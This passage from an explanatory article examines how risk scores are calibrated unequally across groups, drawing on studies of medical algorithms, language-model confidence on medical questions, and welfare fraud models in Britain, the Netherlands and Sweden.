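If the measurement error varies as much as the true values do, the relationship between the measurement and the outcome is half as steep. A model trained mainly on people with accurate measurements then reacts too strongly to noisy ones, so it gives the group with noisy measurements scores that are too extreme, with a calibration slope below 1. Adding group membership as an input can correct the slope, but it cannot recover the information lost to noise. The corrected scores are less spread out and rank the group's members less well.

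### Fairness training that removes group information

A model calculates its score from a *representation*, an internal summary of the inputs. Some developers worry that the model will misuse information about a person's group. They therefore train it so that the representation has the same distribution in every group. A second model could not then predict a person's group from the representation.

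When a model's representations have the same distribution in every group, its scores do too, so every group gets the same average score. If the groups have different base rates, that average must be wrong for at least one of them. The calibration gap between two groups then equals the difference between their base rates.

Parikh and colleagues demonstrated this on two standard datasets, among others. In Adult, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and in Dutch, whether a person has a high-level occupation. They deleted half of the women with a positive outcome to widen the difference in base rates, then trained models with and without the constraint. With the constraint, the results were:

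| | Adult, women | Adult, men | Dutch, women | Dutch, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the training data | 6% | 31% | 20% | 62% |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.06 | 1.34 | 0.51 | 1.65 |
| Intercept with the slope held at 1 (ideal: 0) | −1.36 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 1.07 |
| Average score minus observed rate, in percentage points | +11.6 | −11.2 | +22.4 | −21.9 |

Scores were too high for women and too low for men in both datasets. Under ordinary training, the slopes for women had been 0.96 and 0.98. The slope of 0.06 means that the scores were almost useless for identifying which women in Adult earned more.

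The calibration gap rose from 2 to 23 percentage points in Adult and from 22 to 44 in Dutch. The differences in base rates predict gaps of 25 and 42 points, so the argument about averages accounts for nearly all of the gap. The constraint also reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 in Adult and from 0.90 to 0.71 in Dutch.

The Adult and Dutch datasets probably started from such different gaps because their inputs reveal sex to different degrees. Adult records whether someone is a husband or a wife, and a second model could recover sex from the representation learned in ordinary training with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.77 in Dutch. On chest X-rays, where the AUC was 0.98, ordinary training left a calibration gap of only about one point between the sexes. Removing most of the information about sex raised the gap to 10 points for fluid in the lungs and 7 points for an enlarged heart.

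A milder constraint makes the distributions match only among people with the same outcome. This preserved most of the AUC and brought the slopes back to about where they had been. But the calibration gap was still 15 points in Adult and 23 points in Dutch, where it was slightly larger than under ordinary training.

Parikh and colleagues exaggerated the differences in base rates in their experiments, so a typical application would suffer less. But even with the Dutch dataset's natural base rates of about 33% and 63%, the constraint produced a gap of 31 points. The researchers accept that models sometimes use group membership as a harmful shortcut, and recommend removing only the information that accurate prediction does not need. They also found that several popular methods fail to remove the information they target, which may explain why earlier studies reported that such training helped.

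### The pattern each cause leaves

A calibration curve for each group can narrow down the cause but rarely identifies it, because several causes can shift the intercept and more than one can act at once.

| Cause | Typical pattern in the affected group |
|---|---|
| The model cannot see a relevant difference | Shifted intercept if the difference affects everyone similarly; error in one region of scores if it affects only some members |
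| Too few training examples | Shifted intercept if the group's base rate is unusual; wrong slope if its inputs predict the outcome more or less strongly than usual |
| Base rate changed after training | Shifted intercept, with the slope still at 1 |
| Less accurate inputs | Slope below 1 if the errors are random; error in one region of scores if readings are consistently too high or too low and matter mainly for some patients |
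| Training that removes group information | Intercepts shifted in opposite directions; wrong slopes too if the constraint ignores the outcome |

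## What has unequal calibration done in medicine?

### The care-management score

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex health needs for care-management programmes, which offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, they found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score from the software.

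The score was well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but it predicted cost. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and spending but not race, to estimate how much a patient's care would cost the following year. At the median score, that care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing the scores with actual costs would therefore have revealed little wrong.

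The hospital used the score to find patients who needed care, but Black patients were, on average, sicker than White patients with the same score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on how often people see a doctor, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

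Cost understated how sick Black patients were because they received less care than White patients with the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Less of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to poor relations between Black patients and the health system. The shortfall is easy to overlook because Black patients, who were much sicker overall, cost more on average ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for White patients).

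Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. The paper's best-known figure is that this share would rise to 46.5% if the disparity disappeared. To get it, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients actually had in the year the score was predicting, which no model can know in advance. To see what a usable score would do, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label:

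| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This gain from changing the label is large, though smaller than the simulated one.

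Doctors did little to correct the score. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could enrol them in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been selected at random.

Cost was a defensible label because the programme aimed partly to save money and the most expensive patients might plausibly benefit most. The rest of the industry also used cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted it.

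The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. As of 2019, they hoped to build such improvements into a future version of the product. According to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), the study prompted many more audits, but no single method of reducing bias has become best practice.

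### Scores that are too high for everyone, but not equally

Gupta and colleagues found a calibration gap in their own audit at UC Davis Health in California. The health system had built a model to predict which patients would be hospitalized or visit an emergency department in the next 12 months, so that care managers could contact them first. The developers trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without such an event, although only 4.6% of patients were hospitalized in a year, so its scores were too high for every group.

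The scores were less inflated for some groups than for others. Among the 114,311 patients in the audit, Black and Hispanic patients had roughly 14% higher odds of going into hospital than White patients with the same score. Patients from the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods had about 19% higher odds than those from the healthiest quarter.

The scores were closer to actual risk for Black and Hispanic patients, which Gupta and colleagues describe as slightly better calibration. This does not help those patients, because staff can contact only a limited number of people and White patients, whose scores are more inflated, move up the queue.

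Staff considered patients with a score of at least 60 for the programme. Of the patients above this threshold, 33.5% of Black patients and 20.1% of White patients went into hospital. Most of this difference must come from something other than the calibration gap, because raising the odds by 14% would only turn 20.1% into about 22%. Black patients went into hospital twice as often as White patients overall, and Black patients above the threshold may have had higher scores than White patients above it.

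The model understated Black patients' risk relative to White patients, yet it missed a smaller share of the Black patients who were later hospitalized. It flagged 51% of them, compared with 39% of the White patients who were later hospitalized. The health system kept the threshold at 60, partly because of staff capacity, and changed its outreach instead, for example by trying to reach patients at different times of the month.

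Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, had a similar problem with a model that refers inpatients to dietitians. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's scores with dietitians' assessments. The researchers recalibrated the model on data from 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022, 24% of whom were malnourished, and tested the new scores on 17,278 patients from 2023.

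| | Black patients, before | Black patients, after | White patients, before | White patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept (ideal: 0) | −1.07 | 0.00 | −1.17 | −0.15 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 1.43 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| Average distance between predicted and observed risk, in percentage points | 17 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Reported Brier score | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

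Before recalibration, about 26% of Black patients and 24% of White patients with a score of 50% were actually malnourished. Scores were far too high for both groups, and the difference between the groups was small by comparison. The difference between the sexes was larger, with about 18% of women and 29% of men malnourished at the same score. The model ranked Black and White patients about equally well, so comparing AUCs would not have revealed the difference in calibration.

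The Brier scores are hard to interpret. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Liou and colleagues accordingly treat the decreases in the table as improvements. But they label these figures "rescaled", and higher is better on the usual rescaled version.

Recalibration made the scores more accurate but caused the model to miss more patients. The share of malnourished patients it flagged fell from 75% to 35%, and among women it fell to 27%. Precision rose from 47% to 60%. A threshold that suits inflated scores is too high once the scores are corrected. Liou and colleagues expect a lower threshold to catch more cases. A hospital that corrected the scores but kept the old threshold could end up with more untreated malnutrition.

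### When a high score can cost a patient treatment

Intensive care units use severity scores to estimate how likely patients are to die. During the COVID-19 pandemic, professional societies and policy groups proposed using them to decide who should get scarce ventilators. A score that is too high could then lead doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who would have survived.

Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested three such scores on about 167,000 American admissions. Two of the scores, APACHE IVa and OASIS, give a probability of death. This table shows how many patients died for every 100 deaths that each score predicted:

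| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa (many hospitals, 2014–15) | 67 | 73 | 76 | 77 |
| OASIS (one Boston hospital, 2001–12) | 68 | 64 | 81 | 95 |

Both scores predicted too many deaths in every group, and the error was largest for Black and Hispanic patients. These errors did not show up in the AUCs, which for APACHE IVa were 0.89 for Hispanic patients, 0.87 for Black patients and 0.86 for White and Asian patients.

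The third score, SOFA, adds up ratings of how badly six organ systems are failing. It does not give a probability, so Sarkar and colleagues compared death rates among patients with similar scores. Black patients again tended to die less often than White patients, most clearly at low to moderately high scores. Guidelines from New York and Michigan proposed 12 as a cut-off for intensive care and a treatment review for patients whose scores stayed between 8 and 11. Under such rules, a Black patient could lose a ventilator despite having a better chance of survival than a White patient with the same score. The records all predate the pandemic, so the study cannot show how many patients these rules harmed.

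The effect on triage also depends on which patients the errors affect. Modenesi and colleagues traced much of APACHE IVa's error to a low-risk group that made up half of the stays they audited, and in which predicted mortality was more than twice the actual rate. Errors in this group are unlikely to change who gets a ventilator, because these patients are far from any plausible cut-off. The errors can still distort comparisons between hospitals, which use the same scores to judge whether more of a unit's patients die than expected. A unit with mostly Black patients would seem to perform better than it does.

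Nobody knows why the gap exists. The scores were old by the time of the study, so improvements in care since then could explain why they predicted too many deaths overall, but not why the error differed between groups. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that Black and Hispanic patients more often arrive with long-standing abnormal results, such as high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. The same reading would then reflect a smaller change from their usual state than it would in other patients, so its meaning would differ between groups, as it does with pulse oximeters.

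### Equal AUCs and hidden errors in skin cancer detection

Dominique and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on the leading models from the 2020 skin cancer competition. They first compared AUCs for men and women on 10,982 images, 261 of which showed melanomas, and found no statistically significant differences. Among patients over 50, for example, the winning model had an AUC of 0.942 for women and 0.955 for men.

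They then applied a test that searches for any group whose risk the model overestimates or underestimates, without needing a predefined list of groups. They ran it on the winning model and two of its component models, using both the competition images and a separate set of 603 images from a New York cancer centre. It found both overestimated and underestimated groups every time. Age was usually the patient characteristic most strongly linked to the errors.

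The test shows that errors exist but not that they are large. The researchers set its tolerance to zero, so in a big enough sample even a trivial error would count as a failure. The study also provides no evidence about dark skin. The New York images included only 22 from the fourth of six standard skin types and none from the two darkest, so the researchers compared only the two lightest types.

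The consequences for patients are also uncertain. At a threshold that caught about 95% of melanomas in the New York images, the winning model wrongly flagged 46% of harmless lesions in patients under 65 and 76% in older patients. But melanomas were twice as common among the older patients' lesions, so a perfectly calibrated model might still have had a higher false positive rate for them.

### A model that passed

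Some models pass a check of their calibration in each group, although passing can mean less than it seems. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from the records of 6,940 patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Nearly 30% of them had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a related event within three years. The ratio of observed to predicted events was 1.00 in each of the four groups the researchers checked (Black patients, White patients, women and men).

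This result follows largely from how the model was fitted and checked. The model is a logistic regression with Black race and sex among its inputs, and the researchers checked the groups on the same data they had used to fit it. When a standard logistic regression includes an indicator for a group, its average prediction for that group always equals the group's average outcome in the data used to fit it.

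Checking the error across the range of scores is more informative, because adding an indicator for a group does not guarantee that this error will be small. Here it was small, averaging 1.5 percentage points for Black patients and about 1 point for the other groups. The model did worse for people who use both drugs, who had no indicator of their own. They had 21% more events than predicted, but there were only 261 of them, so this could be chance.

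The data also left out many people, because patients who had no event counted only if they returned to the health system after three years. People who stay well have less reason to return, so the model may overstate risk for everyone. Harris and colleagues say the model needs testing on outside data before doctors use it.

### Should clinical formulas include race?

The cardiovascular model uses race as an input. Many doctors now object to this, and several medical societies have called for removing race from clinical rules. A study of lung cancer screening shows what can happen when developers remove it.

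Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, used a model that estimates how many days of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. A person qualifies if the gain is at least 16.2 days. The estimate rises with the person's risk of dying from lung cancer and falls with their risk of dying from any cause, which shortens their life expectancy.

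After accounting for smoking and other risk factors, African Americans die of lung cancer at a rate 48% higher than White Americans. The model without race predicted only 72 lung cancer deaths for every 100 that occurred among African Americans, with a wide uncertainty range of 52 to 100. Applying this model to a national survey of 25,601 people who had smoked reduced the number of African Americans who qualified for screening by 39%. It raised the number of Hispanic Americans who qualified by 108% and the number of Asian Americans by 73%. Both groups have lower estimated risks of lung cancer death than White people with similar histories, so many of the newly eligible people would undergo scans that offer them little benefit.

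This is the strongest evidence for including race in these models. Most of their data come from White patients, so a model without race tends to assign everyone the predicted risk of a White person with the same history. Removing race can therefore deny care to the people it was meant to protect. Lowering the screening threshold for minority groups is a poor substitute, because it also selects people for whom screening does more harm than good.

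The case against including race starts with formulas that harmed patients. Race-specific rules for kidney disease and obstructive lung disease applied different standards to the same test results. As Landy and colleagues note, some patients went without a diagnosis, and therefore without care, because of their race. Race is also a crude stand-in for the things that affect health. Sarkar and colleagues note that genetic differences are larger within ethnic groups than between them, and that health varies with income and education within each group. An adjustment for race is the same for every Black patient, whatever their income.

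Including race can also build past neglect into a score. In the care-management data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted cost from race and the number of conditions would subtract about that much for every Black patient. It would be better calibrated to cost than a model without race but worse at finding Black patients who need help.

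Much of the disagreement therefore stems from differences in the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Adding race to a model that predicts death from lung cancer can correct an error, because those deaths are a reasonably reliable record of what doctors want to prevent. It can make an existing error worse if the model predicts spending or diagnoses, which depend on access to care. A rule that sets a separate standard of normal for each race is riskier still, because it can count a patient's disease as normal.

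An accurate prediction can also seem unfair to act on. African Americans who have smoked have a shorter life expectancy than similar White Americans, which reduces their estimated gain from lung cancer screening. If they die earlier because of poor access to care, denying them screening for that reason adds to the injustice. Landy and colleagues tested a compromise that keeps race in the lung cancer estimate but calculates life expectancy twice, once with the person's own race and once as if they were White. It then uses whichever result gives the larger estimated benefit. This raised the number of eligible African Americans by 13%, and nobody lost eligibility.

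The compromise deliberately overestimates life expectancy for some people. They will be screened, and bear the risks of screening, even though their expected gain is below the usual standard. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight we give to past injustice, which we cannot decide by checking calibration.

### Language models and medical questions

A language model's medical answer can include or imply a level of confidence, which a clinic might use to decide which answers a doctor should check. That confidence can be unreliable for some patients, just as a risk score can.

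Unequal calibration differs from giving different advice to different people. If a model changes its recommendation when a question mentions that the patient is gay, the change may be harmful, but it does not show whether the model's confidence is accurate. To check that, researchers have to compare the model's confidence with its share of correct answers, both with and without that detail. Suppose a model is 80% confident in both cases, but is right 80% of the time without the detail and 70% of the time with it. It is then overconfident by 10 percentage points for patients described as gay.

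*Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested nine language models on 2,364 medical questions, along with versions that mentioned the patient's sexual orientation or religion. Describing the patient as homosexual consistently made the models less accurate, and the identity details also made their confidence less reliable. The effect of combining identities was not the sum of their separate effects, so testing each identity alone would not predict how a model handles a patient who has both. A clinic that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor could therefore miss more errors for some patients than for others.

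Most of the evidence on languages comes from outside medicine. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight families of models in more than 100 languages. Meta's LLaMA3 had an average expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Even Aya, which was designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language, including English. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar results, in which calibration was worst in languages that have little training data or differ greatly from English. LLaMA3 dates from 2024, so these figures may not describe current models.

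*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two models with downloadable weights were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions in both languages. The questions differed between the languages, so the study cannot show whether the models' confidence was less accurate in Arabic. Adjusting a single number that controls a model's overall confidence removed most of the error in that confidence.

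But correcting the confidence did not necessarily make it useful, because calibrated confidence, like a calibrated risk score, can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Letting the models withhold their lowest-confidence answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

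## What do unequal scores do in benefits and fraud checks?

Benefits agencies use risk scores mainly to decide whose claims to check, whereas hospitals use them mainly to offer help. A benefits score that is too high exposes honest people to delay and suspicion.

### The British model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance to cover bills. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in these requests. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, describes the process. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If that score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker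 has reviewed the request. The caseworker does not see the score or know whether the model made the referral.

Age is the only model input that British equality law protects. DWP includes it because it can affect the size of an advance.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July, is the department's first detailed comparison of how the model treats different groups. It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and uses two measures. The *referral rate* is the share of scored requests that the model refers to a caseworker. The *confirmation rate* is the share of referred requests that the caseworker then refuses to pay. This is the model's precision, with the caseworker's refusal as the label.

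DWP published ratios instead of the rates themselves. It divided each group's rate by the rate for a comparison group, so a referral ratio of 2 means the model referred requests from that group twice as often as those from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Confirmation ratio | DWP's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
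| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

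The clearest problem is with older claimants. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers confirmed the older group's referrals only 58% as often. As a result, 2.8 times as many referrals led to about 1.6 times as many refusals.

The figures for people aged 66 and over are more extreme but less reliable. This group made up 0.1% of the data and is unusual, because it includes only people who qualify through a partner or are moving from an older benefit. Even so, with a referral ratio of 49, it must have accounted for a few per cent of all referrals.

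UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes an audit report from July 2023. By then, DWP was already running weekly checks because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. The model uses age as an input, so the bias cannot come from a lack of information about age. The training data may have included too few older claimants, or the pattern of fraud may have changed since training, but DWP has not published an explanation.

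### Does it matter whether the ratios move together?

DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. The idea is that if a group has more fraud, the model should refer its members more often, and caseworkers should confirm more of those referrals. By this rule, the model works well for couples and badly for non-UK nationals, although the ratios suggest something closer to the opposite.

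Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, but the rule doesn't measure how far below. Caseworkers confirmed referrals of couples about a quarter as often as referrals of single claimants (a ratio of 0.24), which suggests that the model overstates the risk for the couples it refers. DWP separately labels any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". The couples' confirmation ratio is notable by this test, but DWP still judged the overall result good.

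The model fails the test for non-UK nationals because it referred them more often but caseworkers did not confirm those referrals more often. But the confirmation ratio of 0.97 is statistically indistinguishable from 1, which is what we would expect if referrals were equally reliable for both groups. To pass, the model's referrals of non-UK nationals would have to be more reliable than its referrals of UK nationals.

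An example with invented counts makes this easier to see. Suppose each group makes 10,000 requests, the model refers 500 from single claimants and 500 from UK nationals, and caseworkers refuse 30% of those. DWP's ratios then give the other two columns:

| | Single claimants | Couples | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 500 | 415 | 500 | 1,135 |
| Refused after review | 150 | 30 | 150 | 330 |
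| Paid after review | 350 | 385 | 350 | 805 |
| Confirmation rate | 30% | 7% | 30% | 29% |

If the model had scored all of these referrals at 30%, its scores would be right for single claimants and UK nationals, almost right for non-UK nationals, and about four times too high for couples. The scores for non-UK nationals would fail the department's rule, but the scores for couples would pass.

The example also shows that couples can face more needless checks than single claimants even though the model refers couples less often. With DWP's ratios, this happens whenever caseworkers confirm more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants. Referrals of people who report an illness are also less reliable, at 0.55, but the model refers these people so rarely that they probably face fewer needless checks overall.

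### What the ratios cannot settle

Even if the scores are calibrated, a group can have lower precision among referred cases because more of its referrals are only just above the threshold.

This explanation has a limit, because calibrated scores should give every group a confirmation rate at least as high as the threshold, apart from chance. With a threshold of 5%, confirmation rates of 30% for single claimants and 7% for couples could both come from calibrated scores. With a threshold of 25%, couples would need a rate of at least 25%, and a ratio of 0.24 would put the rate for single claimants above 100%, which is impossible. DWP has not published the threshold or the actual confirmation rates, so the couples' figure is evidence that the scores overstate their risk but does not prove it.

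The scores could be miscalibrated even though the confirmation rates for UK and non-UK nationals were nearly equal. If the referred non-UK nationals had higher scores on average, caseworkers should have confirmed a larger share of their referrals. An equal confirmation rate would then mean that the model overstated their risk.

The label is also uncertain, because DWP counts a referral as correct if a caseworker refuses the request, and a refusal is not proof of fraud. The National Audit Office notes that people under review have to find and provide extra evidence. An honest claimant who can't do this in time might be refused and counted as a fraudster. If this happens more often to non-UK nationals, perhaps because their documents are harder to check, the ratio of 0.97 overstates the accuracy of the model's referrals of them. The department also feeds review outcomes back into the model,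 so mistaken refusals could affect later scores.

The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a summary of its report, states that the model over-referred both older claimants and non-UK nationals. The evidence is good for older claimants but weaker for non-UK nationals. Honest non-UK nationals probably face more checks, as in the example, where 805 of them had a payment held up compared with 350 UK nationals. But whether the model refers non-UK nationals *too* often depends on how common fraud is among their requests.

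DWP has not published that figure for any group. It says consistent ratios are a sign that referrals match the prevalence of fraud in each group, but neither ratio measures prevalence. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told Parliament that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of requests are fraudulent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

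The department has some of the data it would need to check the model's errors group by group. Caseworkers review a random sample that includes requests the model rates as low-risk, partly to find out what fraud it misses. DWP has used this sample to report that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. If the sample is large enough, DWP could also use it to estimate how much fraud the model misses in each group. Because the model gives each request a probability, DWP could also compare these probabilities with outcomes for each group.

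### The department's defence and its critics

The department's best argument is that reviewing only the riskiest requests for an advance is better for most claimants. It can pay most people on the same day, whereas it used to require everyone who wanted an advance to attend a face-to-face appointment.

DWP also argues that the referrals do little harm because a caseworker makes every decision, a person who is refused an advance can request another, and a refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim. The department gave a similar defence after an earlier internal analysis came to light. In Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, a spokesperson said that the tool "does not replace human judgement".

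Among people whom the model referred and a caseworker then approved, the median delay was one day. This is reassuring for the typical case, but it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The figure also leaves out honest people whose requests caseworkers wrongly refused. Even a short delay can matter to someone who has asked for an advance because they can't pay their bills.

In December 2025, DWP told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests for advances that caseworkers then refused. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) puts this at about 2,300 refusals a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the number of advances the department pays. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said these figures raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

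DWP replies that its controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud than this. It estimates that fraud in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and the estimates don't show how much of any fall was due to the model. The department also cannot say what the model costs, because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analysis.

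Another criticism is that nobody can check the model for most kinds of discrimination. Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". British law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but DWP tested the model only for age. It relies on an optional questionnaire for most of the others, and analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered. Too few of the claimants the model referred had done so.

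The 70% rule has a sound purpose, since people who answer an optional questionnaire may differ from those who don't, which could make a result misleading. But the rule avoids this by producing no result. DWP also warns against treating nationality, illness or being in a couple as proxies for race, disability or marriage. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, argues that they are proxies. The group wants the government to stop using any tool that has unexplained bias.

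### What happened next

DWP promised to retrain the model and then measure whether the disparities had shrunk. In December 2025, it published an official record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which confirms that the model learns from the outcomes of past requests. The department withheld most details of the data and the model's design, saying fraudsters could use them.

Trendall reported in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" would give details of the retraining later in the year. DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. DWP does not appear to have published a separate fairness assessment for 2025–26.

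The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into whether the model discriminates by nationality and closed the case in August 2026 without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the department showed the IMA classified information, which assured it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model.

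This rules out one kind of discrimination, but it doesn't explain why the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. A model can produce unequal scores without using nationality, just as the American lending model audited by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues did without using race. The watchdog also concluded that European citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage. Readers can't check this against DWP's published figures, which group all non-UK nationals together.

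In October, the member of parliament Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave no figures. It replied that it does not use AI to refer claims *directly* for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). DWP apparently does not count a caseworker's review of an advance as a fraud investigation.

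DWP may soon use similar scores much more widely. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP is testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff still making all the decisions. The National Audit Office says DWP had carried out 1.15 million of these reviews by March 2025. Unequal scores could therefore affect far more people in these reviews than they do in advances. Big Brother Watch says internal analyses of several pilot tools have found disparities by characteristics such as age and nationality.

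### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it designed Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports published a detailed account of the project in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The designers chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score, so staff could see why it had flagged someone.

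In the city's tests, the model was still more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it reweighted the training data to give more weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had done nothing wrong. In tests after this change, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch people about equally often.

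Reweighting changes the risk that a score represents. If every honest case in a group counts 1.5 times, the odds of wrongdoing that the model learns for that group are divided by 1.5. A score of 40% (odds of 2 to 3) then becomes about 31% (odds of 4 to 9). If the original score was accurate, the new one is too low. But if investigators had been harsher on people with non-Western nationalities, the records would exaggerate their risk, and the lower score might be closer to the truth. Equal false positive rates don't show which score is more accurate.

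The adjustment is also imprecise because Smart Check did not use nationality as an input. Reweighting could lower a person's score only if their inputs resembled those of the reweighted cases, so it would have helped some Dutch applicants and missed some non-Dutch applicants.

In 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on live applications. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also did not improve on the work of caseworkers, and the city decided to stop the project.

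The city had equalised the model's errors on old cases, but this did not carry over to new ones. Nobody has established why the bias changed. The city had trained and corrected the model using data on people it had investigated in the past, and new applicants may have been different. The pilot was also small, so chance may have played a part.

### Rotterdam and Sweden

Rotterdam used a model until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Its 315 inputs included gender, age and how well a person spoke Dutch. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and showed in 2023 that traits such as being a woman or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. To find out whether the scores were too high for women, we would need to know how often women with a given score had broken the rules, but Rotterdam's records cover only the people it investigated.

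The Swedish evidence is more useful because the Social Insurance Agency also investigated some people at random. The agency used a model to look for fraud in a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data on people the agency had selected in 2017. They found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It was also worse at catching men and high earners who had broken the rules.

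These are differences in error rates, so they show who bore the burden of the model's mistakes but not whether its scores were miscalibrated.

### When a rule names the group

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is often cited as an example of what unequal scores can do. The tax authority used a model to select applications for closer checks. This case differs from the others because the model's designers included Dutch citizenship as an input, so not being Dutch could raise an applicant's risk score.

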